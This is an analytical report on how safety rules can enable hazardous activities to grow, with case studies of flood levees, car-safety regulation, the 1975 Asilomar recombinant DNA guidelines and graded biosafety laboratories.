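# Historical safety regimes that legitimized the expansion of hazardous technologies

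## What it means for a safety regime to legitimize a hazard

After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the US government paid for better levees around New Orleans to hold back floodwater. *New Orleans, Louisiana, and Resilience after Katrina* (Beatley, 2009) reports that protecting existing buildings supplied only 21% of the benefits that justified the project, and that planners expected the other 79% to come from new development that the levees would make feasible. In August 2005, Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed the levees, killed more than 1,800 people in Louisiana and Mississippi, and caused over $200 billion in damage.

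Safety rules, usually thought of as a restraint on a dangerous activity, can also make it acceptable enough to grow. Versions of the New Orleans story exist for genetic engineering, high-security laboratories, nuclear power, low-tar cigarettes and nuclear weapons tests. Critics of the leading AI companies similarly regard the companies' published safety policies as permission to keep building more capable models. How well each of these stories holds up depends on the exact claim.

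A safety regime is the set of rules, standards, institutions and review practices that govern the risks of an activity. It can be a law or a code that scientists or firms adopt among themselves. To legitimize an activity is to make it appear acceptable to those who could stop, fund or use it. A regime is enabling if the activity grows more than it would have without the regime, and constraining if the activity grows less or ends.

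The last two definitions compare the level of activity with what it would have been without the regime, not with its level the year before. An industry can therefore expand under a constraining regime, if it would have expanded faster without one, and shrink under an enabling regime. Calling a regime "enabling" is not a criticism. Few people would object to an enabling regime in which careful testing reassures enough parents for a good vaccine to spread.

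### Growth, cause and harm

The complaint that safety rules "just let the industry expand" conflates three claims: that the activity grew after the rules were introduced, that it grew because of them, and that the growth did more harm than good.

Counting reactors, laboratories or houses before and after a safety regime began can show growth, but not that the regime caused it. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maps the "100-year floodplain", land with at least a 1% chance of flooding in any given year, and flood regulations apply inside the boundary but not just outside it. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* (Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues, 2024) found that 24% of all developed land in the 2,330 counties studied lay outside the boundary but within 250 metres of it. The paper treats this as evidence that the policy encourages building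 at the edge of the danger zone. But developed land in that strip grew by 18% between 2001 and 2019, no faster than developed land a mile away, and growth across all the zones outside the floodplain ranged from 17% to 20%. Americans were building towns near rivers long before FEMA mapped floodplains, which could produce the same concentration.

Claiming that rules caused growth requires an account of what would have happened without them. For most hazardous technologies, the serious alternatives are a ban, unregulated growth, or slow abandonment. If the activity would have been banned, all of it is due to the rules, including its accidents and benefits. If it would have grown just as fast without rules, the rules enabled nothing, and any risk they removed was a gain. Slow abandonment is easier to overlook. If investors and customers would have gradually left, rules can enable an activity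 even when it only holds steady.

The evidence is indirect because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can compare places that had the rules with places that didn't, and check whether growth began when the rules arrived. They can also check whether a ban was a realistic possibility at the time or only an activist demand, and read what funders and planners wrote before anyone knew the outcome. The 79% figure from New Orleans is good evidence from such planning records, since it shows that growth was part of the case for the levees from the start. It is still a forecast, though, and an agency that has to show that benefits exceed costs has a reason to predict high growth.

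Net harm is even harder to establish. It requires weighing the extra accidents from extra activity, and any damage to people outside that activity, against two things: the accidents that the rules prevented in activity that would have happened anyway, and the benefits of the extra activity. Leaving out those benefits makes every enabling regime a mistake by definition.

### The levee effect

Flood defences are a useful test of these claims because governments built levees along some stretches of river and not others. The levee effect is the tendency of flood defences to encourage building on flood plains. *Sociohydrology*, a review of research on people and water, credits the geographer Gilbert White with identifying the problem in the 1940s. According to the introduction to *Interview with Gilbert F. White*, his 1942 dissertation, *Human Adjustment to Floods*, grew out of doubts he had already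 begun to raise about levees and dams.

White later led a University of Chicago team that surveyed building on flood plains across the country. Resources' *The rush to build below the flood marks* reported the team's main finding, that the United States had spent $4 billion on flood protection in the 21 years since 1936, yet average yearly flood losses had still risen. Developers started building as soon as the government announced a project, before the engineers had begun work. White's team concluded that the Army Corps of Engineers, the agency that builds the levees, had become "one of the major real estate developers in the country", against its own inclinations.

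Rising flood losses alone don't prove that the levees were to blame, because a richer and more populous country has more to lose in any flood. People were also crowding onto flood plains well before 1936. The scientist WJ McGee surveyed the plains in 1891 and complained that, as the population grew, men had "rushed into" the flood's "chosen path", in a passage that Resources reprinted. A defender of the levees can fairly argue that many of the houses there would have been built without them.

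Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared house building in places with and without new levees. They found that new levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50%, an effect that weakened over time but lasted for decades. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combined records of thousands of levee systems with about 70 years of annual land-use data. After a levee was built, the spread of built-up land generally sped up more behind it than in the surrounding county. This is close to the evidence that the causal claim requires, although growth slowed in some counties after the levee went up. Ding and colleagues think that later laws and regulations may gradually have reversed the effect in the country as a whole. If so, a government can build levees and still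 control the development that follows.

In *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, the planning scholar Raymond Burby (2006) concluded that the US federal government had substantially increased the potential for catastrophic losses by trying to make hazardous areas safer. He named this pattern the "safe development paradox." Char Jabbar, a village in Bangladesh, fits the pattern. Many people moved in behind new levees built there in 1964. In November 1970, a cyclone sent water over the levees, and the flood killed about 6,000 people.

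Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality*, looked for the same pattern along Bangladesh's Jamuna River, whose west bank has had a levee since the 1960s. In one pair of districts, population density rose by 22 people per square kilometre a year on the protected side and by 10 on the unprotected side. In an extreme flood in 2017, the death rate in the districts' rural areas was 3 per 100,000 people behind the levee and 1 per 100,000 without one, although water covered similar shares of both areas. The growth figures are more persuasive than the death rates, which amount to about three deaths among some 111,000 people in the protected rural area and one or two among 146,000 in the unprotected one. Ferdous and colleagues advise caution because literacy and other conditions differed between their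 sites.

They also record that areas protected by the levee suffered less damage from ordinary yearly floods, attracted more investment and had more homes with electricity. In the United States, UC Davis reports research finding that the Sny levee system on the Mississippi prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, mostly to farming, but could put up to 8 feet of additional water on the town of Hannibal, Missouri. In its report on White's study, Resources allowed that building on a flood plain may be warranted, so long as the occupants understand the risk and don't add to anyone else's. The people living behind the Sny levee might meet the first condition, but the added flood risk to Hannibal makes it hard for them to meet the second.

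### Four routes from safety rules to growth

Safety rules can lead to growth by reassuring the public. As new flood defences for the West Bank of New Orleans took shape, Claims Journal (2009) quoted the local politician Ricky Templet as saying, "Some people will be able to sleep at night now." Robert Bea, a civil engineer at Berkeley, thought residents should not feel too secure. The Army Corps of Engineers had designed the system for a 100-year storm, whereas the Dutch build dikes to protect land for many centuries. Reassurance can be justified, but it becomes a problem when rules increase people's sense of safety more than their actual safety. Homeowners and voters are not well placed to tell the difference.

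Safety rules can also end a halt. When scientists or governments stop an activity because nobody has agreed on a safe way to do it, agreement on a set of precautions removes the stated reason for stopping. The burden of making a case then shifts from those who want to resume to those who object. Molecular biologists went through this with recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Because the activity had stopped for a time, it is a little easier than usual to judge what would have happened without the rules. It is still uncertain how long the halt would have lasted, and the dispute may be entirely about that.

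A safety standard can also legitimize a hazard financially, because it makes the risk easier for lenders and insurers to price and gives a firm that has complied something to show a court after an accident. FEMA accredits levees that meet its requirements and, as UC Davis notes, then leaves the land behind them out of its flood hazard maps. Beatley writes that in New Orleans, levees and federal flood insurance together led to massive urban growth that turned wetlands into houses. The levees would have drawn fewer builders if the property behind them had not been insurable.

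Finally, safety rules legitimize a hazard by narrowing the debate from whether to accept it to how to manage it. In *Unnatural Disaster*, an article on the Mississippi floods, Larry Buss, who chaired the Army Corps' committee on flood-proofing, says that once a levee complies with the federal insurance programme, floodplain management behind it stops and all kinds of development can follow as if the floodplain were no longer there. The town then debates how high the levee should be instead of whether anyone should live on the land. Claims Journal expected building requirements on the West Bank to become laxer, if anything, once the new system was complete.

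### When safer units add up to more harm

Whether growth outweighs safety is partly a matter of arithmetic. Risk per unit is the expected harm from one reactor, laboratory, test, cigarette or model. Aggregate risk is the expected harm from all the units together:

expected harm = number of units × chance of an accident per unit × loss per accident

Suppose that rules cut the chance of an accident by a share s, and that the activity ends up G times as large as it would have been without them. If the loss per accident stays the same, expected harm is now G(1 − s) times what it would have been. It rises only when

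G(1 − s) > 1, which is the same as G > 1/(1 − s).

If the rules halve the risk of each unit of activity (s = 50%), activity must more than double before total harm rises. If they cut it by 90%, activity must grow more than tenfold. These are large increases, and many regimes that enabled growth will still have reduced total harm.

When safety rules reduce risk less than people believe, it takes less growth than they expect to raise total harm. Suppose a regulator claims that its rules cut the harm per unit of activity by 90%, but the true figure is 10%. Total harm then rises once the activity grows by more than about 11%, since 1/0.9 is roughly 1.11. If people trust the claim and let the activity grow tenfold, believing this only uses up the safety gain, expected harm rises to nine times its original level. Had they known the true figure, they would have had no reason to allow nearly that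 much growth.

G compares the amount of an activity under the rules with the amount there would have been without them, which is hard to estimate. If an activity quadruples under a regime but would have doubled anyway, G is 2. If the alternative was a ban, G is undefined because there would have been no activity to compare with. Every accident is then an additional one, and the regime has to be judged by whether the activity was worth the risk that remained.

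The levee findings look less serious when the extra building is weighed against the protection. Even if levees had led to 50% more houses on the flood plain, expected losses would rise only if the levees cut the chance of flooding by less than a third. A 50% faster rate of building would take a long time to add that many houses. Georgic and Klaiber conclude only that extra building may "partially offset" the protection.

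Levees stop small floods but fail in great ones, so when a loss comes it can be larger than before, and it falls on everyone behind the levee at once. If the loss per accident grows, the formula has to include that growth in the multiplication too. Many people would also regard a single flood that kills 1,800 as worse than a long run of small floods with the same total death toll, and an expected value doesn't reflect that preference.

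A small chance per unit also accumulates. If each of N units has an independent chance p of an accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident that year is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The same formula covers one unit over N years. Sanchez and colleagues point out that a house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. Similarly, if 100 hypothetical laboratories each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident per year, the chance of at least one accident is about 9.5% in a year and 63% over ten years. Staff at any one laboratory could still work a whole career without seeing an accident. If each laboratory became ten times safer but there were ten times as many, every director could truthfully report a tenfold improvement, yet the yearly chance of at least one accident would still be about 9.5%. Outsiders should care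 about this chance across all laboratories when one accident might do nearly all the damage, as with an escaped virus.

### Risk compensation

The true size of s depends on behaviour as well as engineering. Risk compensation is the idea that people who feel better protected take more risks, because they accept a certain level of perceived danger in return for an activity's benefits. It reduces s by changing what each person does, whereas the levee effect raises G by adding more houses.

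The best-known argument for it concerns cars. In 1968, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued 29 vehicle standards, covering features such as seat belts. The economist Sam Peltzman reasoned that drivers in safer cars would offset part of the extra safety by driving faster or less carefully. His most confident conclusion in 1975, reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) explains that additional deaths among people outside the cars, such as pedestrians, supposedly cancelled out the lives saved inside them. In terms of the formula, Peltzman had put s at zero for road deaths as a whole. The summary of his *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) is more cautious about drivers, describing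 the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

Later studies have given little support to Peltzman's full offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation by drivers, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model on richer data and found little or no offset. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belt use lowered total road deaths, and it found no significant support for compensation. However, belts saved significantly fewer lives than NHTSA had estimated.

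Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated that work with data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5–9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants. Most of their estimates show no rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. But their footnotes report that when they weighted states by population, states that moved from a weaker belt law to a stronger one had more such deaths in three of four versions of the analysis.

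Some drivers probably do compensate a little. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* notes that most empirical tests have found evidence of offsetting behaviour, a weaker claim than Peltzman's and one compatible with nearly everything above. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, says that later work proved Peltzman's results erroneous. Research on other equipment is mixed. The literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study in which helmets made no difference to cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster when wearing them. Users are likely to compensate more when they can easily undo the protection, as smokers can by drawing harder on a low-tar cigarette.

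NHTSA estimates in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* that its standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. A regulator may overstate the benefits of its own rules, and Cohen and Einav's result on belts is further reason to lower the estimate, but the error would have to be enormous for Peltzman's estimate of zero to be right. Total US road deaths also fell, from more than 52,000 in 1970 to about 36,000 in 2019, while the fatality rate dropped to a quarter of its 1970 level, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety*. If that rate is per mile, these figures imply that driving grew about 2.8-fold, well short of the fourfold growth that would have kept total deaths at their 1970 level. Better roads and hospitals presumably account for part of the improvement. Americans had many reasons to drive more after 1970, and these figures cannot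 show whether safer cars were one of them.

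## Ending a voluntary halt: the Asilomar guidelines on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In July 1974, a group of leading American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off some of these experiments, because nobody knew whether they might create a new disease. The following February, scientists meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California agreed on terms for resuming, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned those terms into detailed guidelines. The technique then spread to thousands of laboratories and gave rise to the biotechnology industry.

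*Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) explains the basic method. Researchers use an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA separate from a bacterium's main chromosome, and to cut up DNA from another organism, such as a frog. When they mix the two, some of the loops close around a piece of frog DNA. The researchers put these loops back into bacteria, and each time a bacterium divides, it copies the frog DNA along with its own. The foreign piece is usually less than a thousandth of the bacterium's total DNA. If the bacterium can also read the new gene, it makes the corresponding protein, which is how bacteria came to produce human insulin.

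### The call for a halt

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to grow the virus's genes inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. That June, Mertz described the plan at a summer course in New York, and one of the instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that the altered bacteria might escape and carry tumour genes into people. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment that autumn.

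Laboratories at the time were casual about germs. Fredrickson, who directed NIH during the controversy, describes researchers handling viruses on open tables and sucking cultures into pipettes by mouth, protected only by a cotton plug. A microbiologist quoted in Peterson (2010), *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, recalled that most early researchers had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and didn't know the usual procedures for avoiding infection.

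The experiments soon became much easier. Mertz and a colleague found that one enzyme left "sticky" ends on the DNA it cut, so pieces from any two sources would join. In 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the enzyme to combine two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and grew the result in *E. coli*. When Boyer described the work at a conference that June, the audience voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. By October, Cohen, Boyer and another of Berg's students, John Morrow, had copied frog DNA in bacteria.

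The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee, which published its recommendations in July 1974. The committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. For experiments with other animal DNA, the committee asked only that scientists think carefully first. It also asked NIH to draw up guidelines and called for an international meeting. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that everyone observed the moratorium. It covered only part of the field, though, and had no legal force.

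### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975. David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), opened the meeting by reminding them that if they could not reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to.

The conference nearly failed. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the July letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, held out for stricter rules on animal viruses. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability to the scientists, and one of them suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over their experiments. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to unite.

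The next morning Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, pressed for a vote on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." It passed overwhelmingly. When Berg put the full statement to a vote at about noon, only four or five people opposed it, including Watson and Cohen. A new NIH committee, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), met the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

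### How the guidelines worked

*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarizes the two principles the conference had settled on: scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment, and the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. NIH applied these principles to many types of experiment in the guidelines it issued in June 1976.

Physical containment had four levels, which were the forerunners of today's biosafety levels. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations. In P3, air flowed inward through the whole room to keep germs from drifting out. In P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets, with further barriers around them.

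Biological containment meant using organisms that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, used a long-domesticated strain of *E. coli* called K-12. For EK2 and EK3, researchers weakened K-12 further, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature or by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile. NIH required data on survival before approving a weakened strain. Brenner had championed biological containment at Asilomar, and it was attractive because it let researchers make a worrying experiment safer without building a highly secure laboratory.

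NIH prohibited some experiments, including certain work with antibiotic resistance and any deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment. Each university had to have a biosafety committee to oversee the rest.

The guidelines ended the moratorium but restricted more research than it had. Experiments that cloned random fragments of mammalian DNA, which the 1974 letter had only asked scientists to consider carefully, now needed special facilities that few universities had. In the preface to a later memoir, Fredrickson wrote that the Asilomar rules had severely limited experiments and "paradoxically hobbled" attempts to find out how large the risks were.

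In 1976 the guidelines applied only to NIH-funded research. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, but private firms could ignore them. During 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, and committees heard more than 100 witnesses, but no bill reached the floor of either house. In 1980 NIH created a voluntary scheme for industry. By 1983, according to Talbot, an NIH official, 51 companies had registered their safety committees.

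### Cambridge considers a ban

The most serious attempt to stop the research came from the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts. In June 1976 the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story about Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory, and it reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. He held public hearings and asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. The council then imposed a halt. Scheffler (2025) says in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that it was for three months and covered all recombinant DNA research in the city, while Talbot says it was for six months and covered only P3 and P4 work.

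The city appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer, and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business. The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony and in January 1977 recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additional restrictions. The council enacted these recommendations in February and banned P4 work entirely. David Baltimore complained to MIT that the city now forbade research that NIH allowed.

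The best evidence that the guidelines legitimized the research comes from Cambridge. The city had broad powers over public health, and a ban was a real possibility, but a board of outsiders with no research grants to protect accepted the NIH rules as the basis for letting the work continue. The board members did not think the rules were enough on their own, which suggests that they had looked at them critically.

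### The rules relax

In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. NIH took another 18 months to revise its guidelines, partly because the 1976 version contained no procedure for changing them. NIH then lifted the restrictions quickly. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Talbot and Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes the main steps.

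| Date | What NIH changed |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lowered containment for most experiments, exempted the least worrying classes, and added a procedure for future revisions |
| January 1980 | Lowered containment for many K-12 experiments; many researchers now had to notify only their local committee |
| November 1980 | Lowered containment for more host organisms and eased notification again |
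| July 1981 | Exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simplified the guidelines but kept them mandatory for NIH grantees, with prior review for certain experiments |

According to Johnson, about 80% of studies used E. coli K-12. If that share held steady, the 1981 exemption freed about four-fifths of the research from the guidelines, five years after they began.

Some of the scientists who had organized Asilomar wanted to relax the guidelines further. In April 1981 Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning them into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group objected, and in February 1982 the RAC voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory.

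Meanwhile, the use of recombinant DNA grew enormously. By 1983, according to Talbot, scientists in thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones. Scheffler reports that commercial applications soon made up at least 95% of the technique's use, which put most of it beyond the legal reach of the NIH guidelines. Pharmaceutical companies' research spending rose from $1.5 billion in 1980 to $22.4 billion in 2000, by the industry's own count, but those figures cover every kind of drug research, so the increase can't all be attributed to gene splicing.

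### What the organizers left out

Critics of Asilomar object mainly to its agenda. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) lists Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge review board, and J. Benjamin Hurlbut among the scholars who fault the conference for treating a social question as a technical one. The record supports them on the facts. In his opening remarks, Baltimore set aside the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of gene splicing in weapons. The organizers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but did not. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

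Ecology also received little attention at the meeting. A French participant, Philippe Kourilsky, regretted the absence of "ecologists with a global point of view". That same year, Robert Sinsheimer, an American biologist who also attended, complained that participants had ignored the prospect of people re-engineering the planet's plants and animals, according to Inf'OGM (2025), a French campaign site. NIH's ban on releasing engineered organisms partly addressed this complaint by postponing the question for a while.

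Commerce was the most awkward omission. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity might derail the safety discussion. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, before NIH had issued its guidelines. Stanford argued that it could use its patent to make companies follow safety rules, but Yi finds little evidence that this restrained anyone racing to clone insulin.

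The narrow agenda can be defended. Baltimore's reason was that ethics and politics would obscure the technical discussion, and four days were barely enough for that discussion alone. Leaving out weapons also looked reasonable at the time. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, came into effect a month after Asilomar. But some of the scientists also had an interest in keeping the discussion narrow. Berg later wrote, as quoted in *Trust in Science*, that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". By defining the matter as one of laboratory safety, the scientists also established that people who understood laboratories should manage it.

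Critics also charge that self-regulation headed off legislation. Scheffler summarizes the historian Susan Wright's view that the important event at the national level was a "non-decision", Congress's failure to regulate private work. But most of the bills came after the guidelines, so the guidelines did not stop Congress from trying to legislate. The bills failed while members disagreed over their provisions, scientists such as Cohen campaigned against them, and experts were becoming less worried about the hazard. Having working guidelines must have made it easier for Congress to do nothing, but this was one reason among several.

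### The defenders' record

Defenders can point out that the feared hazards never appeared. Talbot wrote in 1983 that ten years of experiments had not demonstrated any. Containment did sometimes fail. In June 1982, a technician at the biotechnology firm Biogen poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink in Cambridge. The company's president sampled water from the sewers afterward, but Scheffler records no illness.

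This largely settles whether the growth did more harm than good, at least for work of this kind. If the risk per experiment is close to zero, doing thousands of times as many experiments adds very little expected harm. It doesn't show that the guidelines worked, because they can't have prevented accidents that wouldn't have happened anyway. It also doesn't show that scientists were right to resume in 1975, when they didn't know this. Fredrickson, a defender of Asilomar, says that a fair judge should disregard both the absence of disasters and the later benefits.

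The rules mostly followed the evidence. The first relaxation came after the Falmouth workshop and after the discovery that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, so bacteria were less likely to express them by accident. But NIH finished its plan for a systematic programme of risk experiments only in September 1979, nine months after it had lowered containment for most work. The early relaxation relied heavily on the judgment of experts, many of whom wanted to use the technique.

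Insulin was only a partial success for the guidelines. Cloning the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory, so Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founder of Biogen, took his experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare research centre. At UCSF, a researcher used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, and the group kept working with the clones after discovering the breach. Genentech won the race in 1978, before NIH relaxed the rules, by building an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not cover. NIH helped at the next stage by reviewing and approving proposals that companies voluntarily submitted for large-scale production of insulin and other proteins.

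LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the RAC, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee set research back by two or three years at most. Walters is a sympathetic source, and his figure is a judgment. But if it is roughly right, the guidelines at first constrained research, compared with a world in which nobody had raised the alarm.

### If Congress had acted

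If Asilomar had failed, the result would probably have been a patchwork, with some laboratories resuming without rules and some cities banning the work, until Congress stepped in. Research was unlikely to carry on as before once scientists had raised the alarm. The moratorium was also unlikely to last for decades, because it depended on the goodwill of competitors, and Watson had abandoned it within seven months.

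Some of the 1977 bills would have stopped all recombinant DNA research until someone had assessed the risks. Others would have licensed laboratories and researchers. The government's own interagency committee asked for a law that extended the NIH guidelines to private industry. This last proposal seems the most plausible, and it would have differed from what happened mainly by binding companies.

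Cambridge provides a rough test, because its ordinance did bind companies. Biogen went there in 1980, although its managers knew the rules were stricter than elsewhere in the country. They wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and one executive noted that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought" while neighbouring towns remained uncertain. When Biogen discovered that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance, it worked with officials to write a new one. It accepted inspections and health monitoring but resisted an annual permit review that might close its plant after it had spent millions.

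The Genetics Institute, another new firm, tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. Two hundred residents attended a meeting on the proposal in early 1981, the city refused a permit, and the firm gave up the site. It next went to Boston, where its arrival led to another fight and a new ordinance, and then settled in Cambridge in 1982. Lenders and landlords later asked the Cambridge biohazards committee for proof that a company had passed its review. By 2009 the industry's trade association was rating towns on their readiness for biotechnology, and the clearest way to earn its top rating was to copy Cambridge's ordinance. Ninety communities around Boston had their own rules by 2024.

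These companies found it easier to enter a town with binding rules than one without any, which is strong, direct evidence that a safety regime can help an industry expand. But this evidence comes from one region with two famous universities. The industry also grew in California, where Genentech and its rival Cetus looked for towns that would not interfere with them. A national law with a long moratorium could have seriously damaged the field.

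Still, the Boston experience weakens the assumption, shared by critics and scientists, that recombinant DNA flourished because it escaped legislation. A moderate statute would probably have permitted much the same growth. It would have changed who made the decisions, and it would have covered the companies that soon did most of the recombinant DNA work.

### Fifty years later

In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar again, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that they spent the next three months producing 27 "entreaties", each supported by at least a tenth of the participants. They did not try to produce a single statement like the one from 1975.

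The new agenda restored much of what the old one had excluded. One entreaty condemns biological weapons, which participants felt they had to address after decades of revelations that states and others had violated the treaty. Another deals with releasing engineered organisms, now that farmers use engineered bacteria on millions of acres. But GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) publicized an open statement in which opponents challenged the meeting's democratic legitimacy, much as Science for the People had done in 1975.

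Historians writing for the anniversary also drew different lessons. Yi concludes that the moratorium, however admirable its intentions, failed to deal with the commercial motives already present. Scheffler thinks historians have focused too much on Washington and academic scientists, and missed how towns and companies kept reopening the questions of 1975 for decades.

Recent calls not to build mirror bacteria contrast more sharply with the 1974 halt. Such bacteria would be made from mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that these organisms might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They urged that nobody create them unless strong new evidence showed they would be safe. Berg's committee had asked for a delay until scientists could assess the hazards or contain them, and scientists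 at Asilomar then worked out how to contain them. The mirror-bacteria group did not regard better containment as enough reason to proceed, since one escape might be impossible to reverse.

Asking scientists not to make mirror bacteria was also much easier than asking them to pause recombinant DNA work. By 1974 recombinant DNA was a working technique that any good laboratory could pick up, and Stanford was months away from applying for a patent. Nobody had made a mirror bacterium when the warning appeared, and the scientists who wrote it thought one was probably at least a decade off, so few careers and no industry depended on going ahead.

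## Graded containment and the spread of high-containment laboratories

NIH relaxed most of its recombinant DNA rules within a few years, but the idea of grading laboratories by their containment survived. In 1984, NIH and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, with four similar grades for work on any infectious germ, genetically altered or not. Each grade, or biosafety level (BSL), combines working practices, equipment and features of the building, and adds to the requirements of the level below. The table is based on the summary in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

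| Level | Type of germ | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Standard practices, a bench and a sink |
| BSL-2 | Causes human disease; enters through cuts, the mouth, or membranes such as those of the eyes | Limited access, warning signs, protective clothing, and safety cabinets for work that splashes or makes a mist |
| BSL-3 | Can spread through the air, sometimes with lethal results | Inward airflow, no recirculation of exhaust air, two sets of self-closing doors, decontamination of all waste |
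| BSL-4 | Poses a high risk of life-threatening disease; may spread through the air or in unknown ways | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, a shower on the way out, and a separate building or isolated zone |

Officials call BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories "high-containment". Scientists typically handle West Nile virus and dangerous bird flu at BSL-3, and Ebola and smallpox at BSL-4.

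A germ's risk group is a separate rating. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) defines it by how badly the germ harms people, how easily it spreads and whether medicine can stop it. Group 1 germs don't make healthy adults ill. Group 2 germs rarely cause serious disease. Group 3 germs can kill the person who catches them but pose little risk to the community. Group 4 germs threaten the community too, and there is usually no vaccine or treatment for them.

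A germ's risk group is only one factor in choosing the biosafety level, because the danger also depends on what people do with the germ. The manual recommends BSL-2 precautions for diagnosing anthrax but BSL-3 for experiments that spray it into the air, so a single room can operate at different levels on different days.

Scientists can use the manual to look up how to handle anthrax, but not to decide whether a particular anthrax experiment is worth the risk or how many laboratories should do such experiments. US law added little on either point. Since 2002, any laboratory holding "select agents", which are germs and toxins listed as especially dangerous, has had to register with CDC or the Department of Agriculture. According to *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (Rhodes, 2007), applicants had to describe the aims of their work and show that they met the manual's recommendations,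 but not that the country needed another laboratory. In 2024, *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* was still proposing a body that would decide whether the riskiest pathogen research "should be conducted and under what conditions".

### Building after the anthrax letters

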